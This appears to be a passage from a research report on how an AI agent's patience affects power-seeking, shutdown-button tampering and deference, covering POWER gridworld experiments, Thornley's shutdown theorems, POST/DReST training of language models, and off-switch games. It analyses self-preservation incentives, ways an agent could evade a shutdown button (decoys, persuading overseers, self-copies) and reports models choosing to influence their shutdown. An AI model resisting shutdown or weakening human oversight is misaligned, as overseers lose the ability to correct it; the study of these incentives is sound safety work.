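The correlation also leaves out any loss that is the same in every state. If an AI lowered the human's POWER by 0.3 in all 930 states, the correlation would not change (own illustration). A far-sighted AI could therefore leave the human with much less POWER than a short-sighted one would and still produce a correlation of −0.45.

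If an agent can reverse its moves, the differences in POWER between states also become very small at a high discount factor, as in the earlier single-agent results. The POWER of a lone agent in the maze (own calculation) depends on its number of choices when γ is close to 0. It is 0.667 in a dead end, where the agent can stay or go back, 0.750 in a corridor, where it has three choices, and 0.800 at a junction with three exits, where it has four. As γ approaches 1, its POWER in every cell approaches 0.969, the average value of the best of 31 rewards. A correlation gives the small differences that remain the same weight as the much larger ones at low γ.

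Harris warns against comparing raw POWER figures at different horizons, saying that POWER always rises with the discount factor. This is true for a lone agent in these mazes, where it can stay in any cell. It isn't true in general, since the left state on the small map in the previous section loses POWER as γ rises.

The correlation also weights every state equally, including pairs of positions that the agents would hardly ever reach. Only a handful of states involve corridor blocking. In practice, these states would matter far more than their share of the total if the agents often passed through them, and less if the human seldom entered the corridor.

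The published results compare states with one another. To measure how much power shifts from the human to the AI, one could instead hold the starting state fixed, calculate the human's POWER when the AI still moves at random and again after it has learned its policy, and take the difference. The training procedure already produces all the policies needed. Repeating the comparison with a short-sighted and a far-sighted AI would show directly whether the human loses more power when the AI is far-sighted.

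### Limits of the experiments

The most important limitation for studying patience is that both agents have the same γ. It sets how the human learns to plan, how far ahead the AI plans, and how much later rewards count toward each agent's measured POWER. When the correlation changes between γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the results can't show how much of the change comes from a more patient AI and how much from a human with different habits or a different measure of success.

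The human also never adjusts the policy it learned while the AI was moving at random, even after the AI starts to act with a purpose. A person who had once been trapped in the corridor would presumably stop going in. The human can't bargain with the AI, correct it or switch it off, so nothing in the experiments would count as deference. The experiments represent an extreme case in which the AI learns far faster than people, and they are less informative about a period in which both are still adapting to each other.

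The result may also depend on how the AI moves while the human is learning. Harris used random movement throughout, but reports, again without data, that this choice affected the results fairly strongly in early tests. When the AI followed a fixed rule during this stage, the human tended to end up easier to exploit.

The AI knows the human's policy exactly. With less information, even agents with identical goals might come into conflict. Suppose two builders want the same house, but neither is sure the other would finish it properly. Each has a reason to protect itself and secure materials, and they could end up fighting over them. The perfect agreement found on the 3×3 grid therefore depends partly on the AI's certainty about the human's policy. The maze runs all used independent goals, so they don't show how patience affects an assistant that shares some or all of its principal's goals,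 which is what designers are trying to build.

Giving every state random rewards of equal size is a further simplification. Harris notes that real-world rewards are sparser and that a few outcomes are often worth far more than the rest, and he lists other reward distributions among the things to try next. He describes the findings as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, far short of a comprehensive study. They are good evidence that agents with unrelated goals can have opposed interests in power, and that a longer horizon can reveal a way to gain from restricting someone else, but weak evidence about how often either happens.

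In October 2022, Gladstone AI released the code as a toolkit called POWERplay, so that others could repeat the experiments and design their own with one or two agents. Separating the effect of the AI's patience from the human's would require varying the AI's discount factor alone. Harris's suggestions for further work include looking for more sudden changes at high discount factors, but not giving the two agents different factors. No published experiment seems to have measured two-agent POWER while varying only the AI's discount factor.

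## A shutdown button: what a patient agent will pay to control it

The human in Harris and Suo's maze cannot correct the AI or switch it off. In work on the shutdown problem, the principal has a button that stops the agent. Elliott Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), looks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about agents that can interfere with the button. Only the third involves patience, and it suggests that more patient agents will sacrifice more now to influence the button later.

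### Why a competent agent cares about the button

In the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, in which case there is some chance that the principal presses it at the next step, or it can try to lower or raise that chance. Thornley shows that an agent that prefers the future it expects with the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent the pressing, and one with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause it. The proof needs six conditions. Most amount to ordinary competence, such as thinking at least one step ahead and preferring a better chance of a better outcome. A more contestable condition is that the agent cares about tampering only for its consequences.

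This result would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the Second Theorem shows that a competent agent can rarely lack one. In Thornley's example, an agent that discovers facts may have a short run or a long one, and finds between 0 and 5 facts in either. Among runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Suppose the agent's preferences are transitive, do not depend on what else is on offer, and are complete, meaning that of any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If a short run with 3 facts is exactly as good as a long run with 2, it must be better than a long run with 1 and worse than a long run with 3. Each short run can therefore be exactly as good as at most one long run, so the agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In the other pairs, at least 30, it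 has a preference and therefore a motive to influence the button.

Thornley counts it as a failure if the agent causes the button to be pressed, because this also challenges human control of the button. For example, an agent that would rather be off might misbehave until someone shut it down (own illustration). In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) drops the requirement that the agent not cause the press, since he doesn't assume it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

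### The Third Theorem

Tampering with the button takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could use for its goal. The First Theorem doesn't account for these resources. Thornley's Third Theorem is his reason for doubting that the loss of them would be enough to keep an agent away from the button.

He describes a trajectory, or run, by listing the agent's utility at each step, which measures how far the agent achieves its goal at that step. In ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ the agent gets 6 at step 1 and 2 at step 2, then stops at step 3 because someone has pressed the button. Using this notation means assuming that the agent is indifferent between two trajectories with the same utilities at every step and the same shutdown time. A perfectly patient agent does not discount later utility, so it values ⟨1, 0, 3, 4, shutdown⟩ and ⟨0, 3, 4, 1, shutdown⟩ equally.

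The theorem requires much less patience than that. Take a trajectory ⟨**a**, i, **b**, j, **c**⟩, where i and j are utilities at single steps and the bold letters stand for sequences of any length, including none. An agent has Minimal Patience if, for at least one such trajectory, some e greater than 0, and some k and l, it

1. prefers ⟨**a**, i − e, **b**, j + ke, **c**⟩ to ⟨**a**, i, **b**, j, **c**⟩, and
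2. prefers ⟨**a**, i, **b**, j, **c**⟩ to ⟨**a**, i + e, **b**, j − le, **c**⟩.

In other words, the agent will give up e at the earlier step to gain ke at the later one, and it won't take an extra e early if that means losing le later. Suppose i and j are both 5, e is 2, and k and l are both 2, with nothing else in the sequence (own illustration). The agent then prefers ⟨3, 9⟩ to ⟨5, 5⟩, and ⟨5, 5⟩ to ⟨7, 1⟩. An agent that adds up discounted utilities has both preferences at any γ above 0.5. Thornley doubts that an agent without this much patience would be very useful. Each action starts a new step, so such an agent would never look beyond the next step and would appear to be "flailing wildly".

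The proof compares ⟨**a**, i, **b**, j, **c**⟩ with ⟨**a**, i, **b**, shutdown⟩, in which the agent stops just before it would have received j. Because its preferences are complete, there are three possibilities:

- The agent prefers to continue. It likes ⟨**a**, i − e, **b**, j + ke, **c**⟩ even better, so by transitivity it prefers that to shutdown. In the example, it prefers ⟨3, 9⟩ to ⟨5, shutdown⟩, giving up 2 at step 1 and avoiding shutdown at step 2.
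- The agent prefers shutdown. It likes ⟨**a**, i + e, **b**, j − le, **c**⟩ even less than continuing unchanged, so by transitivity it prefers shutdown to that too. In the example, it prefers ⟨5, shutdown⟩ to ⟨7, 1⟩, passing up an extra 2 at step 1 and getting shutdown at step 2.
- The agent is indifferent between continuing and shutdown. Both chains of preference then go through, so it will make a sacrifice in either direction.

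The same argument works for every set of values that satisfies the two patience conditions, and a useful agent satisfies them for many such sets. A more patient agent accepts a smaller k and l, so if the later gain ke stays the same, the sacrifice e can be larger.

Thornley applies this to the fact-finding agent, which should prefer 101 facts at step 2 to 50 facts at step 1 if it is to be useful. If the agent is indifferent to an empty step before shutdown, it will also give up 50 facts at step 1 to avoid shutdown at step 2 and find the 101. An agent with discount factor γ would give up at most 101γ facts at step 1, which is 50.5 at γ = 0.5, 90.9 at 0.9 and just under 100 at 0.99 (own calculation).

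Only part of the sacrifice in the theorem is made to control the button. The agent prefers ⟨3, 9⟩ to ⟨5, shutdown⟩ partly because giving up 2 now brings an extra 4 later, an ordinary investment that it would make even without a button. To isolate the sacrifice made for control, we can hold the later utility at 5 and count shutdown as 0 (own illustration). The agent will then give up at most 5γ to avoid shutdown, which still rises with γ. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent could tamper with the button for a sacrifice it would accept. Thornley presents the link from these preferences to spending real resources on the button as something the theorem suggests.

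### The price of a 5 per cent risk

Suppose an assistant receives a reward of 1 per step while it runs, and after each step there is a 5 per cent chance that the principal shuts it down for good (own illustration). Without that risk, its expected discounted total is 1/(1−γ). A constant chance of ending works like extra discounting, so the risk lowers the assistant's discount factor from γ to 0.95γ and its total to 1/(1−0.95γ). The difference between the two totals is the most reward the assistant would give up, once, to remove the risk.

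The table also gives the largest share of its earnings the assistant would give up for protection if it had to do so at every step. The last column gives the payoff it would need ten steps from now to justify giving up 1 today, which shows how patient it is in its ordinary work.

| γ | One-off price of removing the risk | Share of earnings worth spending at every step | Payoff needed in ten steps |
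|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.095 | 4.8% | 1,024 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 31% | 2.87 |
| 0.99 | 83 | 83% | 1.11 |

With the button in place, even a perfectly patient assistant runs for only 20 steps on average. At γ = 0.5, the assistant gives little weight to rewards beyond the next step, so the button hardly matters to it. At γ = 0.99, removing the risk of shutdown lengthens its effective horizon from 17 steps to 100.

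A patient agent will also give up more reward to bring about a shutdown it wants. If the assistant loses 1 unit of reward per step while it runs, and the principal never presses the button unprompted, it would give up as much as γ/(1−γ) now to be off from the next step onwards. That is 1 at γ = 0.5, 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99 (own illustration).

Designers could therefore make the agent impatient by giving it higher rewards for early results than for late ones. Thornley finds this promising but sees a drawback at every degree of impatience. The table shows how serious that drawback can be. An assistant with γ = 0.5 would give up almost nothing to control the button, but it would also turn down an investment that returned a thousand times its cost in ten steps.

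According to Thornley, this approach depends on whether people can ensure that the agent would always lose more by tampering than it is willing to give up. A fixed penalty of 50 would deter the assistant in the table at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.99. If the assistant earned 100 per step instead of 1, it would give up as much as 310 at γ = 0.9, so the penalty would fail there too. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI agents, cites Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) for the stricter requirement that the utility gap ruling out evasion of shutdown be infinitely larger than the utility of any task. No reward from the task could then outweigh that gap, however patient the agent is.

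### Training the agent to leave the button alone

Designers might instead train the agent to dislike tampering for its own sake, which would break one of the First Theorem's conditions. They could put the agent in situations where it can block someone's access to the button, and reward it less whenever it does. Thornley worries that the agent may learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training. A powerful agent could also build a decoy button, talk people out of pressing the real one, enlist other agents to block it, or create versions of itself that ignore it. Even a general aversion to tampering might be too weak if the agent later finds an opportunity far larger than any in training. Patience makes both problems worse, because a patient agent will give up more to find a method that training missed and will tamper despite a stronger aversion.

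Thorstad argues that the First Theorem describes the wrong preferences. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement, but prefers to drop it once told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running but prefer to stop if asked. A request also gives the agent evidence that carrying on may end badly, and an agent that cares about people's wishes won't be indifferent between obeying and defying a request. Thorstad grants that agents will not always do what people want, but he thinks it takes a much stronger assumption to conclude that they would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

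This reply is a good one once someone has asked the agent to shut down, but it doesn't fully address patience. The Third Theorem concerns what an agent does before anyone asks. An agent that obeys shutdown requests may still learn to prevent people from making them. To rule this out, its respect for people's wishes would have to cover the requests it could prevent as well as those it receives. Thorstad's own statement of the problem includes this, since it requires that agents not try to prevent shutdown requests where their actions would lead to catastrophe. Whether training produces that kind of respect is an empirical question that neither argument settles.

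### Patience without a preference for a longer run

The Second and Third Theorems apply only to agents with complete preferences. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes dropping that condition by training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Such an agent prefers a long run with 5 facts to a long run with 4, but has no preference between either long run and a short run with 4.

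Ordinary indifference could not produce this pattern, because any improvement to one of two options would make an indifferent agent prefer it. A POST-agent has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, meaning that a small improvement to one option does not make the agent prefer it. So when offered a short run and a long one, the agent picks a length at random and then does as well as it can within that length.

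The Third Theorem's proof fails for a POST-agent because its central step compares a trajectory that continues with one that ends in shutdown. These trajectories have different lengths, so the agent prefers neither, and it is not indifferent between them in the sense the proof needs. A POST-agent can still satisfy Minimal Patience, which compares only trajectories of the same length. The agent can therefore have any discount factor and still sacrifice early utility for later gains within a run.

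Outside simple environments, an agent rarely chooses the length of its run directly, but its actions change the probabilities of different lengths. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies a rule called Neutrality+. When two options could lead to the same finite set of lengths, the agent calculates each option's expected utility given each length, adds these up without weighting them by the probability of each length, and chooses the option with the higher sum. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* that the agent acts roughly as a person might if they were certain they couldn't influence their chance of dying at each moment.

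In the following example (own illustration), blocking the button lowers the agent's reward by 2 whatever happens and makes a long run much more likely. An early investment lowers the reward by 3 if the run is short and raises it by 10 if the run is long.

| Action | Utility if short | Utility if long | Chance of a long run | Expected utility | Neutrality+ sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do neither | 10 | 20 | 50% | 15.0 | 30 |
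| Block the button | 8 | 18 | 95% | 17.5 | 26 |
| Invest | 7 | 30 | 50% | 18.5 | 37 |
| Invest and block | 5 | 28 | 95% | 26.9 | 33 |

An agent that maximises expected utility invests and blocks the button. An agent that follows Neutrality+ also invests, but leaves the button alone, because blocking it lowers utility at both lengths. If blocking did not lower utility, the sums would be equal and the rule would give no reason to block or not to block.

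### Tests on trained agents

To train such agents, Thornley and his co-workers use a reward function called DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays the same small grid many times, collecting coins, and can press a button that delays its shutdown. A coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m

in the i-th run. Here a counts how often the agent has already chosen a run of this length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could collect in a run of this length, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that has chosen the long run twice in a row earns 0.9 times the basic reward for a third long run and 1.11 times for a short one (own calculation). It can't remember its earlier choices, so the best it can do is choose at random. The "discount" in the name applies to repetition, and λ is unrelated to the time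 discount factor γ.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al., 2025) first showed that DReST works for simple agents in gridworlds. Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 variants of unseen designs. They measured neutrality, which is 1 when the agent is equally likely to choose either of two lengths, and usefulness, the share of the available coins it collects given the length it has chosen. They used two standard learning algorithms. Agents trained with ordinary rewards had a neutrality of 0 with both algorithms, and a usefulness of 0.67 and 0.64. Agents trained with DReST had a neutrality of 0.75 and 0.77, and a usefulness of 0.74 with both. The researchers had not expected the gain in usefulness, and suggest that random choice keeps the agents from overfitting to the training grids.

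Those scores show that agents can learn POST, but not whether they will leave the principal in control. A newer write-up of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* comes closer to testing this, with two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. After DReST training on prompts whose outcomes were certain, the models faced 500 prompts in which they could make a longer run more likely. Doing so always raised the expected score but lowered the score at each length, much like blocking the button in the table above. Qwen's average probability of influencing shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Influencing shutdown had been both models' most likely choice on more than half of the prompts, but after training it was the most likely on under 1 per cent. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model's rate of choosing to influence a human overseer fell from 91 to 47 per cent.

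These are large reductions, but the trained models still put a probability of roughly a quarter on giving something up to influence shutdown, which a fully neutral agent would never do. Llama also overgeneralized, becoming reluctant to influence shutdown even when that would have improved its score at every length. All the models were small, and they chose from an explicit menu of options. The experiments compare kinds of training, not discount factors, so they don't show whether neutrality persists as an agent becomes more patient.

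### What neutrality gives up

Thorstad objects that POST makes agents worse at their jobs. In his example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, which would let it collect more coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the longer run would bring. If the short run offers 1 coin and the long run 100, the neutral agent collects 50.5 on average instead of 100 (own illustration). Thorstad compares this to someone who reasons that they will be better off for not having paid their taxes whether or not they end up in jail, forgetting that paying makes jail less likely.

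Cullen and colleagues concede that their measure of usefulness differs from the everyday one, because an agent that collected the most coins overall would have to prefer longer runs. Thornley argues that agents following Neutrality+ can still be useful in the everyday sense, and the team plans to test this. The loss of everyday usefulness should be small where the agent has little influence over how long it runs. It could be serious where staying in operation is part of the job, as for a savings assistant that has to renew its own software licence (own illustration).

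POST also protects only one of the principal's powers. Cullen and colleagues intend it as a backstop for agents whose other preferences may be misaligned. A patient POST-agent could still change the password to the savings account if that helped it at every run length (own illustration). It might also create other agents. According to a reply in the discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, POST alone does not guarantee against this, although exact copies would also be neutral, and a neutral agent would not give up anything to hide its actions from people who might stop it. Thornley expects POST to be easier to instil reliably than good values, because trainers can easily observe the length of a run and the condition is simple to state, but this is not certain.

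### Human override as a cost

*The Veto Variable*, by Aaron Kingsley Clark, extends the argument from a button to any standing human power to change or cancel an agent's goal. If people can revoke the goal at any time, the agent can expect to achieve less of it. Clark calls this a discount, although it has nothing to do with time preference. He argues that it applies to almost any goal the agent holds as settled, meaning that the agent believes people's interventions can't teach it anything about what its goal should be or correct its mistakes in pursuing it.

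Under that condition, a weaker veto is better for the agent, other things being equal. Clark doesn't claim that the agent will therefore attack anyone. It might comply, make itself indispensable or influence the people in charge, depending on the drawbacks of each. A benevolent goal doesn't remove the incentive either. An agent that wants people to flourish has good reason to keep them alive, but it can weaken their veto without harming them. Even if weakening the veto did harm the overseers, they may be a tiny share of the people whose welfare counts. If 100 people oversee a system that serves a million, and the agent weighs everyone's welfare equally, the overseers account for 0.01 per cent of the total (own illustration).

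Clark's argument shows the direction of an agent's incentive but not its size, and he accepts that it does not predict what the agent will do. For the assistant facing a 5 per cent risk of shutdown, a simple case of a settled agent, the size depends heavily on γ. The veto reduces the assistant's expected total by 4.8 per cent at γ = 0.5 and by 83 per cent at γ = 0.99. Clark also grants that his argument does not cover agents with deliberately incomplete preferences, such as POST-agents. However, POST may not prevent resistance to every form of override. Replacing an agent's goal need not change how long it runs, so POST alone would not stop the agent from resisting the change unless its designers counted the replacement as the end of the run.

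An agent that is uncertain about its objective may prefer to leave the button under human control. In the off-switch literature, this result depends on how well calibrated the agent is and how rationally people behave. More generally, an agent that expects to benefit from oversight has a reason to keep it.

The more patient the assistant is, the larger that benefit must be for it to keep the button. Suppose the principal's corrections raise the assistant's reward from 1 to 1 + b per step for as long as the button works, and removing the button ends both the corrections and the 5 per cent risk of shutdown at each step (own illustration). The assistant keeps the button only if b is greater than 0.05γ/(1−γ), which is 0.05 at γ = 0.5, 0.45 at γ = 0.9 and 4.95 at γ = 0.99. In this model, patience strengthens the motive to take control more than the motive to stay correctable, because the assistant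 benefits from corrections only while it is running, and keeping the button cuts its expected run to 20 steps.

The result depends on the principal pressing the button at random. If the principal stops the assistant only when continuing would do harm by the assistant's own standards, the assistant loses nothing by being shut down, and there is no threshold at any discount factor.

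## An assistant unsure of its principal's goal: waiting, deferring or taking control

An assistant can learn from a principal's attempt to stop it only if it is unsure what the principal wants. In that case, it may do better with the principal in charge. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built a theory of deference on this idea. Their best-known model covers a single decision and has no discount factor, so it can't be used to study the effect of patience. In models that include time, a higher discount factor can make an assistant wait too long for instructions or strengthen its existing motive to defer or take control. In some cases, it turns a motive to defer into a motive to take control.

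### A goal that only the principal knows

In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the game as an MDP with two players and an extra parameter, θ, which describes the person's preferences. The person knows θ from the start, while the machine begins with a probability for each possible value and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act. Both try to maximise expected reward, discounted by the same γ.

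The machine's objective is always to maximize the person's reward, even though it doesn't know at first what that reward is. If it sees the person make coffee every morning, it should learn to help with the coffee, not to want coffee. Earlier work on hidden-goal problems treated the person as part of the environment. Modeling the person as a player instead gives them a reason to teach the machine what they want.

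In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1−θ. Suppose θ is 0.49 and the robot initially considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely (own calculation). A person who considers only their own output makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, and the robot infers that they value the two about equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1 one step later.

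Teaching therefore means giving something up now for a later benefit, and a more patient person and robot will give up more. The person also has to adapt the teaching to the robot. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the person's best strategy generally depends on what the robot currently believes, because those beliefs may affect what it does next.

Most early assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extends the approach to an environment with roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. The number of goals matters for deference because an assistant with that many to tell apart may stay uncertain for much longer.

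### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to a machine that can disable its own off switch. The assistant is considering an action but is unsure of the action's value to the principal. It can act at once, bypassing the principal. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the principal to either allow it or switch the assistant off.

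Let U be the action's value to the principal and π(U) the probability that the principal allows it. The assistant's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E means the average over the assistant's beliefs. The first term is the expected value of waiting, and the second is the better of acting and switching off.

Suppose the savings assistant thinks an investment has a 90 per cent chance of gaining the principal 10 and a 10 per cent chance of losing them 40 (own illustration). Investing at once is worth 5 on average. If the principal knows which outcome is coming and decides rationally, they will block the bad investment. Waiting is then worth 9, so Δ is 9 − 5 = 4. If the principal decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth only 2.5 and the assistant does better to invest at once. If the principal gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 9 − 13e, so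 the assistant has a reason to wait if e is below about 31 per cent.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the principal is rational, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the assistant thinks the action could be either good or bad. They compare this to a standard theorem in decision theory, that free information never has negative expected value to someone who can choose whether to act on it. An assistant shut down by a rational principal learns that the action was bad, but it would learn nothing about the action from a shutdown caused by lightning or by a principal who pressed the button at random.

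The incentive shrinks as the assistant becomes more certain. If its beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1, and the principal is rational, Δ is 0.396 when the standard deviation is 2, 0.083 when it is 1, and 0.004 when it is 0.5 (own calculation). When the incentive is that small, a very small chance that the principal will make a mistake is enough to outweigh it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch, because the toddler, unlike the car, doesn't know what the car should do.

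Designers can't solve this by making the assistant as uncertain as possible. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), an assistant that is too certain has little incentive to let an irrational person switch it off, and one that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the assistant produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced that value, and the loss was larger when the assistant had more actions to choose from.

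### Keep or spend: waiting for instructions

Economists had reached a related conclusion about irreversible choices. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows what preserving it is worth. People who preserve the area can still develop it later, but development can't be undone. Developing now therefore gives up the chance to act on what people learn later, a loss that a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves out. This extra value of waiting, often called option value, exists even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk.

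The same reasoning applies to an assistant that must choose between committing its principal's resources and keeping options open. In the following calculation (own illustration), pursuing the right goal is worth 1 per step forever and pursuing a wrong goal is worth 0. The assistant can commit irreversibly now to a guess that is right with probability p, or wait T steps for instructions and then pursue the right goal.

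- Committing now is worth p/(1−γ).
- Waiting is worth γ^T/(1−γ), because the rewards are certain but start T steps late.

The assistant waits for instructions when γ^T is greater than p, where γ is its discount factor, T is the number of steps the instructions take to arrive, and p is the probability that its guess is right. If p is 60 per cent and T is five, it waits when γ is above 0.903. It slightly prefers to commit at γ = 0.9 and clearly prefers to wait at γ = 0.99. In this case, a patient assistant keeps its principal's options open.

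The table shows the longest delay the assistant would accept.

| γ | Guess 60% likely to be right | Guess 95% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 steps | 0 steps |
| 0.99 | 50 steps | 5 steps |
| 0.999 | 510 steps | 51 steps |

As γ approaches 1, the assistant will wait through any finite delay, even if it is already almost sure of the principal's goal. Meanwhile, the principal's options stay open but the principal gets nothing from them. Suppose the principal can benefit for only 100 equally important steps, and the assistant's guess is 60 per cent likely to be right. Committing now gives the principal 60 on average and waiting T steps gives them 100 − T, so waiting more than 40 steps is worse than committing now. An assistant with γ = 0.999 that plans as if the benefits would last for ever would wait all 100 steps. The harm is greater if the principal also discounts later benefits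 more steeply than the assistant does.

One remedy is a deadline of five steps, after which the assistant can act on its guess. If there is an even chance that instructions will never come, waiting is worth 0.8γ⁵/(1−γ). The discount factor above which the assistant waits rises from 0.903 to 0.944, so a very patient assistant still waits, but only for five steps.

The case for waiting also depends on the commitment being irreversible. If the assistant could start on its guess and switch freely when instructions arrived, it would earn p per step until then and 1 per step afterwards, which beats waiting at every discount factor above 0. A patient assistant therefore has a reason to delay a non-refundable purchase, but not to delay drafting a letter that the principal can change later.

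### Defer or take control: a principal who makes mistakes

In the next calculation (this report's own illustration), the assistant immediately starts working on its guess at the principal's goal and must choose whether to take control or leave the principal in charge. If the principal is in charge at step T, they review the work. They always replace a wrong goal with the right one, but they also have probability e of permanently stopping work on a right goal. An assistant that takes control avoids the review and keeps its original goal.

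Until step T, both choices give the same reward. After that, deferring gains 1 per step if the guess was wrong, which has a probability of 1−p, and loses 1 per step if the guess was right and the principal stops it, which has a probability of pe. The value of deferring minus the value of taking control is therefore

[(1−p) − pe] × γ^T/(1−γ).

With T = 10 and e = 0.05, this gives the following values.

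| Chance that the guess is right | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.19 | +4.97 |
| 98% | −0.10 | −2.62 |

The discount factor appears only in the second part of the formula, which is never negative, so it affects the strength of the motive but not its direction. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the motive about 26 times as strong, but it still favours deference in the first row and control in the second. The direction depends on whether the assistant is more likely to be wrong than to be right and stopped by the principal. With e = 0.05, the direction changes at p = 0.952.

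Patience can still change what the assistant does if one of the choices means giving up a fixed amount of reward. As with the shutdown button, a more patient assistant will give up more reward to take control, but here it may also give up more to keep the principal involved. If arranging the review loses 1 unit of reward, the assistant that is 90 per cent sure doesn't arrange it at γ = 0.9 but does at γ = 0.99.

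If the principal reviews the work repeatedly, greater patience can instead make deferring worse for the assistant. Suppose a review takes place every ten steps and each has a 5 per cent chance of permanently stopping a right goal, even one the principal has already corrected. For the assistant that is 90 per cent sure, deferring is then better by 0.10 at γ = 0.9 but worse by 22.8 at γ = 0.99. The first review brings nearly all the benefit, but the risk of a mistaken stop lasts as long as the reviews continue. A principal who wants a patient assistant to defer should therefore try to make stops reversible or make fewer mistakes in later reviews.

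*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves a more general version of the trade-off between obedience and usefulness. In its model, a person gives an order at every step, and a robot that doesn't know the person's preferences decides whether to follow it. The best robot estimates the preferences from all the orders so far and acts on the average estimate. On average, it never does worse than a robot that follows every order, and it obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. When the person makes more mistakes, the robot's advantage eventually becomes larger. It also takes longer to appear, because a less rational person's orders are poorer evidence of what they want.

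The general model includes a discount factor γ, but Milli and colleagues prove these results for a simpler version in which the action at one step does not affect the next step. The robot's best action at each step therefore does not depend on γ. Patience also had no effect on whether deference was better in the single-review calculation.

These results assume that the robot has a correct model of what the person might want. In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, Milli and colleagues also tested robots with wrong models. A robot whose model lacked some of the features disobeyed more than it should and could do worse than one that followed every order. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than one with the correct model, and still did better than one that followed every order. They propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every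 order and checks how often it would have followed a person's first order if it had acted on its own estimate of what the person wants. If it would often have refused, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. With a trial of ten orders, this approach did better than acting on the faulty model, and did no worse in the long run when the model was right.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show that the way developers collect preferences can make people look less reliable than they are. Developers of language models commonly ask people to choose the better of two answers and don't let them say that they can't compare them. Someone forced to choose may pick different answers on different occasions, and the machine will treat this as irrationality. In the single-review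 calculation, this would raise the assistant's estimate of e. An assistant that is 90 per cent sure of its guess stops favouring deference once its estimate of e is above 11 per cent.

Benavoli and colleagues also prove that if people are not fully rational, an assistant will stay under their supervision only if it explicitly represents its own uncertainty about what they want. Many machine-learning models instead produce a single best prediction. An assistant that treats such a prediction as certain has in effect set p to 1, so any chance that a person will stop it by mistake favours taking control.

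### When the assistant could find its own mistake

So far, the assistant that takes control has kept a wrong goal for ever. A capable assistant might notice the mistake itself by reading the principal's messages or watching how they react. Suppose it would do so by step 60 (own illustration), with everything else as in the single-review calculation. The principal's correction at step 10 then saves only 50 steps of wasted work, whereas a mistaken stop still lasts for ever. Deferring minus taking control is now

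(1−p) × (γ¹⁰ − γ⁶⁰)/(1−γ) − pe × γ¹⁰/(1−γ).

The table gives the values for p = 0.9 and e = 0.05.

| γ | Value of being corrected | Value of avoiding a mistaken stop | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.16 | +0.19 |
| 0.99 | 3.57 | 4.07 | −0.50 |
| 0.999 | 4.83 | 44.6 | −39.7 |

The value of correction can't exceed 5 (a 10 per cent chance of saving 50 steps), however patient the assistant is, but the value of control has no such limit. Control is therefore worth more than correction once γ exceeds about 0.988. At γ = 0.9 the result is almost the same as before, because rewards after step 60 hardly count.

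Here too, as the assistant becomes more patient, its incentive to gather power grows faster than its incentive to defer. This happens even though the assistant is trying to give the principal what they want. It takes control because it expects to learn what the principal wants anyway, and because the principal may stop it by mistake.

The result illustrates an objection known as the problem of fully updated deference. An assistant that defers only because it is uncertain has no reason to defer once it has learned everything it can from the principal's corrections. If it still disagrees with the principal then, it will conclude that the principal is mistaken. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where a robot obeyed less and less as it learned the person's preferences, until it followed only the orders it would have chosen itself.

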